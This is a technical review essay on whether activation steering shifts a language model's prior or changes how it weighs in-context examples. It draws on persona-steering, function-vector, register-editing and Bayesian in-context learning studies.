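Several groups have applied these ideas to unsteered language models. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* reported in 2024 that models doing simple reward-learning tasks learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones, a difference that a single evidence weight would not capture.

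In their coin-flip experiments, Gupta and colleagues traced most of the models' errors to the initial lean towards heads, not to the updating. They also tried to set the prior directly, with sentences such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." The sentence had little effect on models without instruction training, which gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever number it contained. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the number was 0 or 100. Examples of actual flips had much more influence, so an experimenter can't assume that a prior stated in the prompt has become the model's prior.

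The discount on older flips varied between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, each new flip multiplied the influence of earlier flips by about 0.88, which gives the model an effective memory of about eight flips. In the instruction-tuned version the factor was 0.47, or about two flips. Instruction tuning also lowered the factor in Gemma-2-2B, but raised it in Mistral-7B from 0.69 to 0.91. These values come from sequences in which the coin's bias changed halfway through, and a Bayesian who suspected a change would also discount old flips. The values may not carry over to in-context examples that consistently show one persona.

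This discount applies to the prior as well as to old evidence. At 0.88 per flip, only about 8% of the prior's initial influence is left after twenty flips. If steering changed only such a model's starting prior, the effect would fade quickly even in log-odds, and a researcher could mistake the fading for a change in how the model weighs evidence. The researcher can avoid this mistake by first estimating the discount without steering.

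The total attention on an example is a poor measure of the evidence weight, or how much the example counts. Gupta and colleagues mixed flips from two coins and compared the attention that each group of flips received with the accuracy of the model's estimate. The correlations were 0.02 and −0.03. Attention may still play a role in updating.

Samanta and colleagues, who adapted Phillips and Edwards's urn experiments to language models, found two complications. Some models, especially small ones, gave visibly different predictions when the same flips arrived one per turn rather than in a single prompt. In a film-recommendation task, larger models were better at identifying which of four types a user belonged to, but not reliably better at predicting the user's next rating. A regression on the predicted ratings alone would show a low evidence weight even if the model had drawn the right conclusion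 about the user but failed to apply it.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) measures how much weight a model gives a source's report. The model receives the prior probability of an urn, the color of one chip, and a report from someone who drew another chip. The reporter tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this. Subtracting the contributions of the prior and the first chip from the model's final log-odds leaves the weight it gave the report, which implies how reliable it took the reporter to be. If 70% of the chips in the red urn and 30% of those in the other urn are red, seeing a red chip should add 0.85 to the log-odds of the red urn. A report of red should add 0.49 if it comes from this reporter and nothing if it comes from someone who answers at random. The same calculation could show whether steering makes a model treat its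 examples as less reliable.

### A design for steering experiments

Bigelow and colleagues varied the steering strength and the number of examples together. A fuller experiment would also vary whether the examples show the persona or its opposite, what share of them agree with each other, and the starting odds. Varying the share that agree changes the evidence without changing the length of the prompt. Different system prompts could set the starting odds, as long as the experimenter confirms that they change the model's answers before any examples appear. Some prompts should contain irrelevant questions and answers of the same length.

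The log-odds below show why these conditions are necessary. They continue the example with a prior of −4 and sixteen examples worth 4 in either direction.

| Effect of steering | No examples | 16 for the persona | 16 against it | 16 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0 | −8 | −4 |
| Prior shifted by −4 | −8 | −4 | −12 | −8 |
| All evidence halved | −4 | −2 | −6 | −4 |
| Push that grows with length | −4 | −2 | −10 | −6 |
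| Only favourable evidence halved | −4 | −2 | −8 | −4 |

The last three rows agree in the first two columns, so an experiment that used only examples of the persona could not distinguish the three effects.

To analyse the full set of conditions, subtract the unsteered log-odds from the steered log-odds for the same prompt and fit

gap = m · (a + r · b + k · E + t · T)

Here b is the unsteered log-odds before any examples, E is the change that the examples produce in the unsteered model, and T is the length of the inserted text. If steering shifts only the prior, only a differs from zero. The coefficient k measures how the weight on the evidence changes with steering strength m, so that weight is 1 + k · m. If steering also changes how much the system prompt counts, r will differ from zero, and t measures any push that grows with the length of the inserted text. Estimating k separately for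 favourable and contrary examples would show any uneven weighting. Because the effect of steering may not be proportional to m, it is safer to estimate the coefficients separately at each strength and then compare them.

Measurement error can make steering appear to reduce the evidence weight when it hasn't. The unsteered log-odds enter E and the gap with opposite signs, so if they are too high by chance, E looks larger, the gap looks smaller, and k turns negative. If a tenth of the variation in E is error, a true weight of 1 will look like 0.9. Measuring E on a separate set of question wordings removes the shared error, and averaging over many wordings reduces the remaining error. The experiment also needs many personas and steering vectors, because testing one vector on a thousand prompts provides little evidence about other vectors.

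The experiment still could not distinguish between some explanations. If steering halved the entire log-odds, it might have weakened the prior and the evidence equally, or it might only have made the final answers less decisive, and the numbers would be the same in both cases. The experiment also could not distinguish a changed prior from a changed reading of the question.

A lower evidence weight is also hard to distinguish from lower trust in the examples. In the urn task with a reporter, suppose steering reduced the reliability that a model assigns to the reporter from 80% to 65%. The report would then keep 49% of its former value as evidence if the urns are 70% one colour, and 46% if they are 95% one colour. A model that instead gave the report about half its former weight would produce almost the same answers.

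## What does the main experiment on steering and in-context examples show?

The main evidence that steering shifts a model's priors is the persona experiment by Bigelow and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their formula, in which steering adds a constant to the log-odds, closely predicts how several models' answers change with steering strength and the number of examples. Steering also changes answers when the prompt contains no examples, so it must do more than reweight them. But it could both shift the prior and change how much weight the model gives the examples, and the researchers don't report fitting a formula that allows for both.

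### Why steering might add a constant

The derivation relies on the linear representation hypothesis. It treats an activation v as a sum of concept directions that are perpendicular to each other, and writes β for the amount of the persona's direction d in v. If the model reads the persona from v linearly, then

log-odds = d · v + c = β · ‖d‖² + c

d · v is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, ‖d‖ is the length of d, and c is a constant. The other concepts add nothing to d · v because their directions are perpendicular to d. Steering replaces v with v + m · d, which raises β by m and the log-odds by m · ‖d‖². With a = ‖d‖², this increase in the log-odds is the term a · m.

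For example, let d be (2, 0) and c be −6. An activation of (1, 3) gives log-odds of 2 − 6 = −4. Sixteen in-context examples might move the activation to (3, 3), which gives 6 − 6 = 0. Steering at m = −1 subtracts (2, 0) from either activation, so the log-odds fall from −4 to −8 without examples and from 0 to −4 with them. The examples and the steering vector move the activation along the same direction, so their effects add, and steering lowers the log-odds by 4 in both cases.

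The paper's intermediate equations have inconsistent signs, but this argument does imply the final formula: log-odds = b + a · m + γ · N^(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues estimate a from the model's answers rather than from the length of the steering vector, because that vector only approximates the direction the model uses. They assign a · m to the prior because that term doesn't depend on the context.

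*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified language model that has one vector for each context and computes its next-token predictions linearly from that vector. The paper's definitions imply that, if the model has learned its training data exactly, steering with a difference of averages at strength m shifts the log-odds between any two tokens by the same amount in every context. The shift is m times the result of taking the average log-odds in contexts that show the behaviour minus the average in contexts that do not. For example, if there are only two possible answers and the persona's answer has a probability of 90% in the first group and 10% in the second, steering at m = 1 adds 4.39 to its log-odds.

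Neither derivation allows steering to change the evidence weight. Both assume that the steered activation already holds everything the model has taken from the context, but in a real model the later layers keep reading the prompt after the edit. Bigelow and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 of 32. They don't say which tokens they steered, but their software library adds the vector at every token by default, according to its documentation, steering-vectors' *Advanced usage*. If they kept that setting, they also edited the activations of the in-context examples, and attention in the later layers then read the edited versions. The experiment tests whether the effects still add together under those conditions.

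### How the experiment worked

The researchers used five questionnaires of 1,000 statements each. Three describe the "dark triad" personality traits of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. The other two describe a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. They picked these personas because they expected models to adopt them rarely without help but almost perfectly within 128 examples, which makes the whole learning curve visible, from near 0% to near 100%.

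They computed the steering vectors from single questions, each followed by the persona's answer or the opposite one. To choose a layer, they tried every second layer at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, and kept the one where steering had the most effect. This was layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B. Steering had no clear effect at most other layers, so the results describe steering at the layer where it works best.

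The main experiment tested every combination of 33 steering strengths, from −10 to 10, and 25 example counts, from 0 to 128. For each combination, the researchers drew 100 random sequences of examples, each followed by a random question, or 82,500 prompts per persona and model. They read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model and averaged the probability of the persona's answer over the 100 prompts.

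They then fitted the formula to 29 of the strengths, using 725 averages for each persona in each model. The formula has only four free parameters: a, b, γ and α. To test its predictions, they left out three neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the remaining data and predicted the missing averages. They repeated this until they had predicted every strength from fits that excluded it.

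### How well the formula predicted the answers

The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual values, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The second column covers answers at steering strengths that the researchers left out of the fit.

| Test | Persona or flipped-label answers | Crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, same personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
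| Gemma-2-9B, same personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | – |
| Persona traits with a high prior | 0.87 | – |
| Flipped sentiment labels | 0.96 | – |

The crossover points follow from setting the log-odds to zero:

N* = [−(b + a · m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

If a is 4 in the worked example (b = −4, γ = 1, α = 0.5), the model needs 4 examples to favour the persona at m = 0.5, 16 without steering, 36 at m = −0.5 and 64 at m = −1. Each equal step away from the persona requires more additional examples than the last.

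Bigelow and colleagues call the line through these points a phase boundary and stress how suddenly behaviour can change there. The formula implies that the change is steep but continuous. In the worked example, raising m by 0.1 at the crossover point raises the probability of a persona answer from 50% to about 60%.

Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few examples. The formula predicted its answers as accurately as it predicted the 8B model's, which suggests that the pattern is not limited to small models. The 70B model is an easier test, though. Sixteen of the 25 example counts are above 8, and if the model is already close to 100% by then, much of the grid is easy to predict.

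The high-prior test used traits such as openness, which the model shows readily without steering or examples. Steering still worked, but the correlation was 0.87, so the predictions account for about 76% of the variation in the answers, compared with 96% at a correlation of 0.98. Part of the drop may be unrelated to the formula, because when most answers are near the ceiling, there is less variation to predict and errors of the same size lower the correlation more. The test also provides less evidence about how steering and examples combine, because the examples have little left to change.

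The flipped-label test uses a labelling rule as the concept. The prompt contains sentences from financial news with their sentiment labels rotated, so that each of the three labels stands in for another. The steering vector is the difference between activations under the rotated and the normal labels. The model needed many more examples to learn the rotation than to adopt a persona, but the formula still predicted the probability of the rotated label with a correlation of 0.96. Additive effects therefore extend beyond yes-or-no personality questionnaires.

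As steering strength increased, the persona probability in Llama-3.1-8B followed an S-shaped curve, which means its log-odds changed linearly. This held for strengths between −3 and 3 for the dark-triad personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Narcissism responded less to small amounts of steering than the other personas did, and it also needed more examples. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model has a weaker signal for this concept, which would weaken both interventions. This fits the idea that examples and steering act along the same direction, although the evidence comes from only one persona.

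### Steering without any examples

Bigelow and colleagues included prompts with no examples. If steering only changed how the model weighs its context, it would have no effect on these prompts. They report that the S-shaped response to steering holds across different numbers of examples. But they fit a single value of a to all 25 example counts, so a doesn't separately estimate the effect of steering when there are no examples.

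Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Why Steering Works*. They steered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on single questions from the psychopathy questionnaire, at the layers Bigelow and colleagues had chosen. At small strengths, the log-odds of the persona's answer typically rose in proportion to m. At larger strengths, the curve bent and eventually flattened.

A shift in log-odds does not always change many answers. When Xu and colleagues counted correct answers on 100 test questions, steering with a difference of averages raised the persona score only from 50% to 53% in Gemma and from 50% to 55% in Qwen. Vectors they trained to produce the behaviour scored up to 99%. But Panickssery and colleagues' averaged corrigibility vector had a larger effect than Xu and colleagues' averaged vectors, also without in-context examples.

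Reweighting the examples cannot by itself explain these results, so a in the formula must be nonzero for at least some concepts and models. Determining whether w also changes with steering strength requires looking at how the effect of steering varies as the number of examples grows.

### Why a correlation of 0.98 leaves room for a changed weight

In the earlier worked example, a prior shift of −4 and a halved evidence weight gave the same crossover point. The persona probabilities calculated for these two cases, at the 25 example counts that Bigelow and colleagues used, have a correlation of 0.98 but differ by up to 15 percentage points. This calculation covers only one steering strength, whereas the published correlations cover the whole grid, but it shows that the wrong account can produce a correlation this high. Any two curves that start low and end high will correlate strongly. Correlation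 also ignores differences in scale, so predictions that varied only half as much as the real answers could still have a correlation of 1 with them.

The crossover results are even less useful for deciding between the two accounts, because a change in evidence weight can produce the same crossover points without any shift in the prior. The correlation of 0.97 between predicted and observed crossovers supports using the formula to predict crossovers, but it doesn't favour either account.

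Leaving out some of the strengths doesn't make the test much harder either. Of the 29 fitted strengths, 21 lie between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.1. When the answers at −0.4, −0.3 and −0.2 are left out, the fit still includes data from −0.5 and −0.1, so the formula mostly has to interpolate. With only four parameters for 725 averages, the formula is unlikely to have fitted noise. The greater risk is that it is too simple, and a test based on interpolation can miss a small systematic error.

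If the evidence weight w does change gradually with m, the change will also be small across most of the tested strengths. For example, if w = 1 + 0.1 · m, it varies only from 0.9 to 1.1 between m = −1 and m = 1. At 36 examples in the worked example, a weight of 0.9 lowers the log-odds by 0.6, which lowers the probability by at most 15 percentage points, and refitting a and γ could offset some of the difference. Each average also has sampling error because it comes from 100 random prompts. The standard error can reach 5 percentage points if the individual probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1.

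Long plateaus make the problem worse. The two accounts differ most in log-odds at long contexts, where the probabilities are close to 100%. The researchers fitted probabilities using cross-entropy, a loss that is larger when the prediction makes the observed answers less probable. If the true log-odds are 12 and the formula gives 8, the added loss is less than one four-thousandth of what it would be if the true log-odds were 0 and the formula gave −4, even though both errors are 4 units. Bigelow and colleagues recognised that the plateaus dominated their data and gave less weight to crowded ranges of example counts. This gives shorter prompts more influence, but the size of the gap at the ceiling still has almost no effect on the fit.

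Averaging over prompts can make the evidence weight seem to change when it hasn't, or hide a real change. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds by 1 on half the prompts and by 7 on the other half, and leaves the evidence weight unchanged. Between 36 and 100 examples, the log-odds without steering rise from 2 to 6, a gain of 4. The average probability with steering rises from 37% to 63%, a gain of only 1.07 in log-odds. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that steering had reduced the evidence weight to 0.27 of its original value. Conversely, if a vector raised the weight in some prompts and lowered it in others, the average curve could look like a simple shift. Bigelow and colleagues say that their formula fits average behaviour better than it fits the raw data. They compare this with findings in psychology that groups can respond optimally even when individuals do not.

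Finally, every example in the persona prompts shows the persona, so even a clear drop in the slope could come from a push that grows with prompt length.

### What happens at large steering strengths

Outside the fitted range, the persona probability moves towards 50%, whereas the additive formula predicts that it moves towards 0% or 100%. The steering strength at which this starts depends on the persona, and in Llama-3.1-8B it is highest for narcissism.

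Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a result that may explain the breakdown. Transformers, the type of network behind these models, rescale activations to a standard size before computing the output. If we add an ever larger multiple of the same vector at every token, that vector eventually makes up almost all of the activation, and rescaling cancels any further growth in its size. In the limit, the output depends only on the steering vector, not the prompt. The researchers also found that the error of steered models on ordinary text levelled off at large strengths, as the proof implies.

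Because the questionnaires balance "Yes" and "No" answers, a model that ignores the prompt averages 50% even if it answers "Yes" to almost every question. Reporting results separately for the "Yes" and "No" halves would show whether strong steering produces random answers or the same answer every time.

If this explanation is right, the evidence weight is close to zero at extreme strengths. The weight is 1 without steering, so it must fall at some strength in between, and the additive formula can only be an approximation that holds near m = 0. The rescaling also suggests how the weight might fall. If the steering vector is perpendicular to the original activation, rescaling shrinks the original activation's contribution by 2% when the vector is a fifth as long as the activation, by 29% when they are the same length, and by 68% when the vector is three times as long. These figures ignore what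 later layers do with the changed activation, but they show how an effect can be nearly additive at small strengths and far from additive at large ones.

The limited range of strengths in the main analysis excludes the breakdown itself, but may not exclude a fall in the weight the model gives to the examples. Suppose a prompt with 64 examples has log-odds of 4 without steering, made up of −4 from the prior and +8 from the examples. If steering only shifts the log-odds, by −4 for each unit of negative strength, they fall to 0 at m = −1 and −4 at m = −2. If steering also reduces the combined effect of the examples and the shift, by 20% at m = −1 and 40% at m = −2, the log-odds fall to −0.8 and then −4. Both cases show a steady fall to the same value, although in the second the examples have lost 40% of their weight.

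### The closest published rival

Xu and colleagues fit a formula in which a changed weight appears explicitly. With letters adapted to the ones used here, it is

log-odds = (h + a · m) · D(m) + c

where h is what the activation contributes before steering, including anything the context has added to it, and c is a constant. The factor D(m) is close to 1 at small strengths and shrinks as steering pushes the activation away from the values that the later layers learned to handle. When D stays at 1, the formula reduces to a constant shift. When D falls, the contribution of the context falls with it, so D plays the role of the evidence weight w. It also shrinks the effect of steering itself.

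Suppose c is −4, the examples contribute √N to h, steering contributes −4 and D is 0.8. Steering then lowers the log-odds by 3.2 with no examples, by 4 with 16 and by 4.8 with 64. This is mostly a shift in the prior, with a moderate loss of evidence weight. A constant shift of −4 would be correct at 16 examples but off by 0.8 at 0 and 64.

The formula fits single-question data well. For the averaged psychopathy vectors, it explains 97% of the variation across steering strengths in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. But a close fit to one smooth curve is not surprising, because the formula is far more flexible than that of Bigelow and colleagues. In addition to a, h and c, it has three parameters for positive strengths and three for negative ones. When Xu and colleagues applied the fitted curves to new psychopathy questions, the curves still explained 86% of the variation in Qwen, but in Gemma they did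 worse than predicting the average. On the power-seeking questions in the same study, they explained 94% and 99% of the variation in the two models, so the failure in Gemma is not general.

The more basic limitation is that Xu and colleagues did not vary the number of in-context examples. In their fits, h is one fixed number per curve. The data show that the response to steering bends at large strengths, but they can't show that steering shrinks the effect of adding examples. A formula in which the steering term levels off but the examples keep their full weight might fit the same curves.

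Xu and colleagues add a useful check for experiments with examples by measuring the total probability that the model gives to the two valid answers, separately from its preference between them. This total is usually highest near m = 0 and declines with strong steering. If it has dropped at some strength, a flatter curve there may reflect damage to the model more than a change in how it weighs evidence. Bigelow and colleagues could apply the same check to their "Yes" and "No" probabilities to decide which strengths to include.

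### The comparison that is missing

The March 2026 version of the paper doesn't report a fit in which the evidence weight varies with steering strength, though the experiment already has the data for one. The simplest such fit replaces γ with γ · (1 + k · m), which adds one parameter. If k is close to zero and adding it doesn't improve predictions on held-out data, the evidence favours a pure shift. If k is clearly different from zero, steering also changes the weight, or does something that looks the same in prompts where all the examples agree. This fit is linear in m, so it would miss a weight that falls in both directions from m = 0, as D does. A second fit should therefore estimate γ separately at each strength.

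A comparison of the two versions should use log-odds and the steep part of the curve, because the correlation across the whole grid is already close to its maximum. The errors would also help distinguish the versions. If steering away from a persona lowers the evidence weight, the additive formula should tend to predict too little persona behaviour at short contexts and too much at long ones. These opposite errors could cancel out, leaving an average close to zero.

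Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one method of constructing steering vectors, and that their theory covers only a concept and its alternative, although the sentiment test had three labels. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. They suggest that these models may represent the concept non-linearly or not at all, or that the method may have failed to find the right direction. They also leave open how the model carries out the updating that their formula describes, and whether the layers where steering works are the ones where it stores its beliefs.

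A side experiment by Bigelow and colleagues raises a doubt about the derivation. They recomputed the psychopathy vector in Llama-3.1-8B with in-context examples placed before the question. Adding just one example made the vector longer and sharply changed its direction. When rescaled to the original vector's length, the new vectors steered the model less effectively than the original did. Bigelow and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and have no explanation for it. The derivation assumes one fixed direction for the persona, so vectors computed with and without examples should point roughly the same way. The contrast between a persona answer and its opposite may mean something different after a run of persona answers, because the opposite answer now also breaks a pattern. In that case, the changed direction would reflect how the researchers built the vectors, and the persona itself could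 still have a single direction. If the persona's own direction depends on the context, the same steering vector could have a different effect as examples accumulate, and *a* would not be constant.

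## Does steering change a belief or only push the answer?

When steering lowers a persona's log-odds by 4 at every prompt length, Bigelow and colleagues attribute the shift to a change in the model's prior. The same constant shift could also come from one extra piece of evidence against the persona, or from a push on the answer that doesn't change the model's inference about the persona.

A changed prior and an extra piece of evidence are hard to tell apart even in principle, and for most purposes they describe the same effect. An independent observation that is 55 times as probable under the model's ordinary character as under the persona subtracts 4 from the persona's log-odds, whatever else the prompt contains. Once the model has taken that observation into account, it is part of the prior for everything that follows. We could distinguish the two if the model gave less weight to older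 evidence, unless steering renewed its push at every token.

Steering might bias the model's output instead of changing a belief. The balanced questionnaires rule out the simplest such bias, a push towards "Yes". But the model might work out which answer the persona would give, and steering might then favour that answer without changing the character the model adopts anywhere else. The formula can't detect this because it treats the probability of the persona's answer as the probability of the persona.

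To tell a changed belief from a biased answer, we can check another prediction that depends on the belief. Suppose chips are drawn from one of two equally likely urns, one with 70% red chips and the other with 30%, so the next chip has a 50% chance of being red. If steering adds 2.20 to the log-odds of the mostly red urn, that urn's probability rises to 90%, and the chance of a red chip should rise to 66%. If steering instead adds 2.20 to the log-odds of the word "red", the chance of a red chip rises to 90%. No belief about the urns could justify that, because even certainty that the chips come from the mostly red urn would raise the chance only to 70%.

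### Editing a state that the model computes with

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task in which a changed belief has exactly one correct consequence. A model reads a list of moves and writes down the state after each one. The state is one of four positions plus a hidden bit. The position depends only on which moves have occurred, but the bit also depends on their order. The update rules come from two eight-element mathematical groups, Q8 and D8. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 28-layer model, separately on each set of rules.

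They then edited the layer 12 activation at the token where the model had just written the current hidden bit, leaving the token itself unchanged. They added the difference between the average activations for the bit's two values, restricted to 16 directions that they call a register. Suppose the text shows a 1 and the next move flips the bit. An unedited model should write 0. If the edit has changed the state that the model computes with to 0, the model should write 1. The next bit matched the edited state in 80% of cases for Q8 and 91% for D8, compared with about 2% when they edited random directions instead.

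A push towards one answer could produce some of these matches, so Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and swapped the upcoming move, using cases where the two moves lead to different bits. The prediction matched the bit for the move in the prompt more often than the bit for the alternative move, by 57 percentage points for Q8 and 68 for D8. A fixed push would give the same answer for both moves, so the difference would be about zero.

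Another possibility is that the edit carries over a ready-made answer. To test this, the researchers copied in an activation from a different sequence, where the model was in the desired state but the next move led to the opposite bit. The model followed the move in the current prompt in 80% of cases for Q8 and 90% for D8, and repeated the answer from the other sequence in the rest.

The effect also lasted. When the model wrote its own trace and the researchers made an edit partway through, the final answer agreed with the edited state in 72% of cases for Q8 and 85% for D8, counting only runs that were correct up to the edit. They did not test Mistral-7B this way, but its next bit matched the edited state in 93% and 94% of cases.

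Much like contrastive activation addition, the edit adds a difference of averages to an activation. So adding a vector can change the state a model computes from. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the researchers had trained the model to write its state at a known token. The same edit did no better than chance in a version trained only on final answers. A persona isn't written at a known token and has no exact update rule.

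### Function vectors and the model's own activations

Shih and colleagues got very different results with function vectors, a steering method that extracts a task from worked examples. For instance, ten pairs such as "dog" and "perro" lead a model to translate the next word into Spanish. Shuffling the Spanish words so that they no longer match the English ones removes the task from the prompt. To build a function vector, researchers find the attention heads (the parallel units within attention) whose outputs best restore the right answer on shuffled prompts, then average those heads' outputs over prompts with correctly matched pairs.

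The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on turning verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B on Spanish translation, with 64 new prompts each. They measured how much each edit to the model's activations on a shuffled prompt raised the log-odds of the right answer against a fixed alternative. For comparison, they replaced the activation at the last token with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. This raised the log-odds by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. The table gives the effect of single-layer edits as a share of those gains.

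| Edit at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, full strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Another task's function vector, full strength | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, full strength | 0.18 | −0.32 |

"Natural size" is the length of the difference between the model's own activations on the correct and the shuffled prompt. At full strength, the function vector was 77 times the median natural size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Steering therefore did not work by recreating the activation that correct examples would have produced at that layer. In Qwen, a vector for another task worked at least as well, so the effect wasn't specific to the task.

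The copied activation may have failed because the researchers edited layers 7 and 8, while the attention heads behind the vectors are in later layers. At layer 7 or 8, the last token may hold little information about the task yet, and the earlier tokens still come from the shuffled prompt. The vector supplies the task earlier and far more strongly than the model does, but later layers could still use it as information about the task.

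To test for a lasting change, the researchers added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had used the vector to work out the task and stored the result elsewhere, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, across four word tasks, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, at around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. This is evidence against an early conversion into a separate belief. It is weaker evidence against the derivation behind the prior-shift account, which equates the belief with the amount of the persona's direction in the activation, so subtracting the vector would remove the belief too.

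Their test with swapped labels is closer to the urn example. The researchers used two arbitrary labels for the answers and switched which one was correct while keeping the task the same. A general signal for the correct answer should favour whichever label is correct. In Qwen, steering instead favoured the same label under both assignments, on average by 0.78 in log-odds when that label was correct and by 1.41 when it was wrong. In Llama, it had almost no effect under one assignment and favoured the wrong label by 0.48 under the other. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels 93% of the time and Llama 70%. An output bias would produce the part of the effect that stays with a particular label.

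Different internal changes can also produce similar answers. In the Q8 task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, compared with 80% for the register edit. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the register's directions. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that later layers might still convert the vector into the register's format, or that the model might hold the state in a second place.

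The comparison with natural activations covers one task and one layer per model, which the researchers picked because steering worked well there. The Qwen and Llama tests differ in task, layer and steering strength, so the contrast between their results may have little to do with the models. The researchers edited activations only at the last token of the prompt, so the results can't rule out a task state spread over several tokens.

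The finding about size also doesn't carry over directly to persona steering. At m = 1, a vector made from a difference of averages is exactly as long as that difference. Most of the strengths in the persona experiment lie between −1 and 1, so its main results don't depend on pushes dozens of times the natural size. We don't know whether persona vectors would pass the subtraction and label tests, because Shih and colleagues ran those tests on function vectors.

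### Ratings that follow a story

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to persona steering, and their results favour the belief interpretation more. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was so far. In one story, a boy falls into a hole, hears cries for help and frees a group of trapped creatures. The happiness rating drops when he falls and recovers after the rescue.

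The researchers trained linear probes to predict these ratings from layer 9 activations, recorded while the model read only the story, with no question about any concept. The probes were typically off by about one point on the ten-point scale, for emotions, for genres and for a mixed set of unrelated concepts. So the activations already contained information that predicted the model's rating, even though it hadn't been asked for one. A probe alone can't show that the model uses this information, so the researchers also steered the model.

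Steering towards happiness shifted the whole trajectory of ratings towards the happy end. Adding a constant to the log-odds would have this effect. But the analysis used ratings, which can't go below 0 or above 10, so the result doesn't show whether each sentence kept its full weight.

The side effects are more informative. Steering for sadness also raised anger ratings and lowered happiness ratings, whereas a push towards high numbers would have raised all three. To predict which ratings would move together, the researchers placed the concepts on a two-dimensional map computed from the model's unsteered ratings. Distance on this map accounted for about 42% of the variation in the size of the side effects for emotions (a correlation of 0.65) and 18% for genres (0.42). It did not predict the side effects for unrelated concepts, such as animals and magic. The distances between emotions also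 closely matched those on a map based on human ratings of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is, with a correlation of 0.93.

If steering made the model believe that a story was sad, related judgements such as anger ratings should change, and they did, but overlap between the vectors is a simpler explanation. If sad and angry stories produce similar activations, the vectors for sadness and anger point in similar directions, and adding one adds some of the other. Anger ratings would then rise without the model inferring anger from sadness. This kind of overlap can't explain the result in the register task, because the correct consequence of the edit changed with the next move. A comparable test for stories would be to steer the model towards sadness and ask a question whose link to sadness depends on the plot, such as whether a character who laughs at funerals is likely to laugh next.

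### Edits that fade in later layers

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues could change the ratings by steering at a single layer with a vector made from a difference of averages, but not with one made from a probe's weights. When they used the probe's weights, probes at successive layers showed the concept rising at the steered layer and returning to normal a few layers later. Steering with probe weights at every layer from 7 to 14 did change the ratings.

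The researchers attribute the fading to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a disturbance. Those layers still have access to the unedited story and could recompute its mood from it. But the readings could also return to normal without any correction. Each layer has its own probe, and the next layers may not carry the edit into the directions their probes read.

The effect of steering along a probe's weights may be lost more easily because the weights needn't point the way the activations move. Suppose a happy story raises the first entry of an activation by 1, while an unrelated feature of the text raises both entries by the same varying amount. The best predictor of happiness is the first entry minus the second, so the probe's weights point along (1, −1). The difference between the average activations for happy and other stories is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights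 also lowers the second entry, which doesn't happen when a story is happier, so later layers may not respond as they would to a happier story.

In the prior-shift account, an edit that fades has an *a* close to zero, even though a probe at the edited layer would show a large change in belief. A probe reading taken right after the edit is therefore poor evidence that steering has changed what the model later uses.

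### What if in-context learning isn't Bayesian?

Calling the shift a prior suggests that models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires, which Falck and colleagues dispute. Their test with made-up data checks what mathematicians call the martingale property, which a Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data carries no information:

P(next outcome | data) = average of P(outcome k steps ahead | data and made-up outcomes in between)

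Suppose a model has read the results of 50 patients in a randomised trial and gives patient 51 a 60% chance of recovery. After it makes up results for patients 51 to 99, its prediction for patient 100 must still average 60%. Falck and colleagues tested this requirement by giving models 50 coin flips and having them generate more. Most of the models roughly met it over 25 more flips, but violations became more common over 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The researchers say their main limitation is that they relied on small synthetic datasets.

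Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers drawn independently from the model removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't guarantee it. Passing the test also wouldn't show that a model infers anything, since a program that copies a randomly chosen earlier answer would pass it perfectly.

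Another reply is to accept the violations and measure how much they worsen predictions. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen2.5 models with an exact Bayesian predictor and measures their extra prediction error in bits. For scale, predicting a fair coin gives an error of one bit per flip. After 256 observations, the extra error per prediction for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models was only 0.020 and 0.011 bits on two-way outcomes, and 0.039 and 0.022 bits on four-way outcomes. By that point, counting frequencies gives almost the same predictions as Bayes' rule, so shorter sequences distinguish the two better. After four observations of a four-way outcome, the 7B model's predictions, averaged over different orders of the observations, were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian predictor than to raw frequencies.

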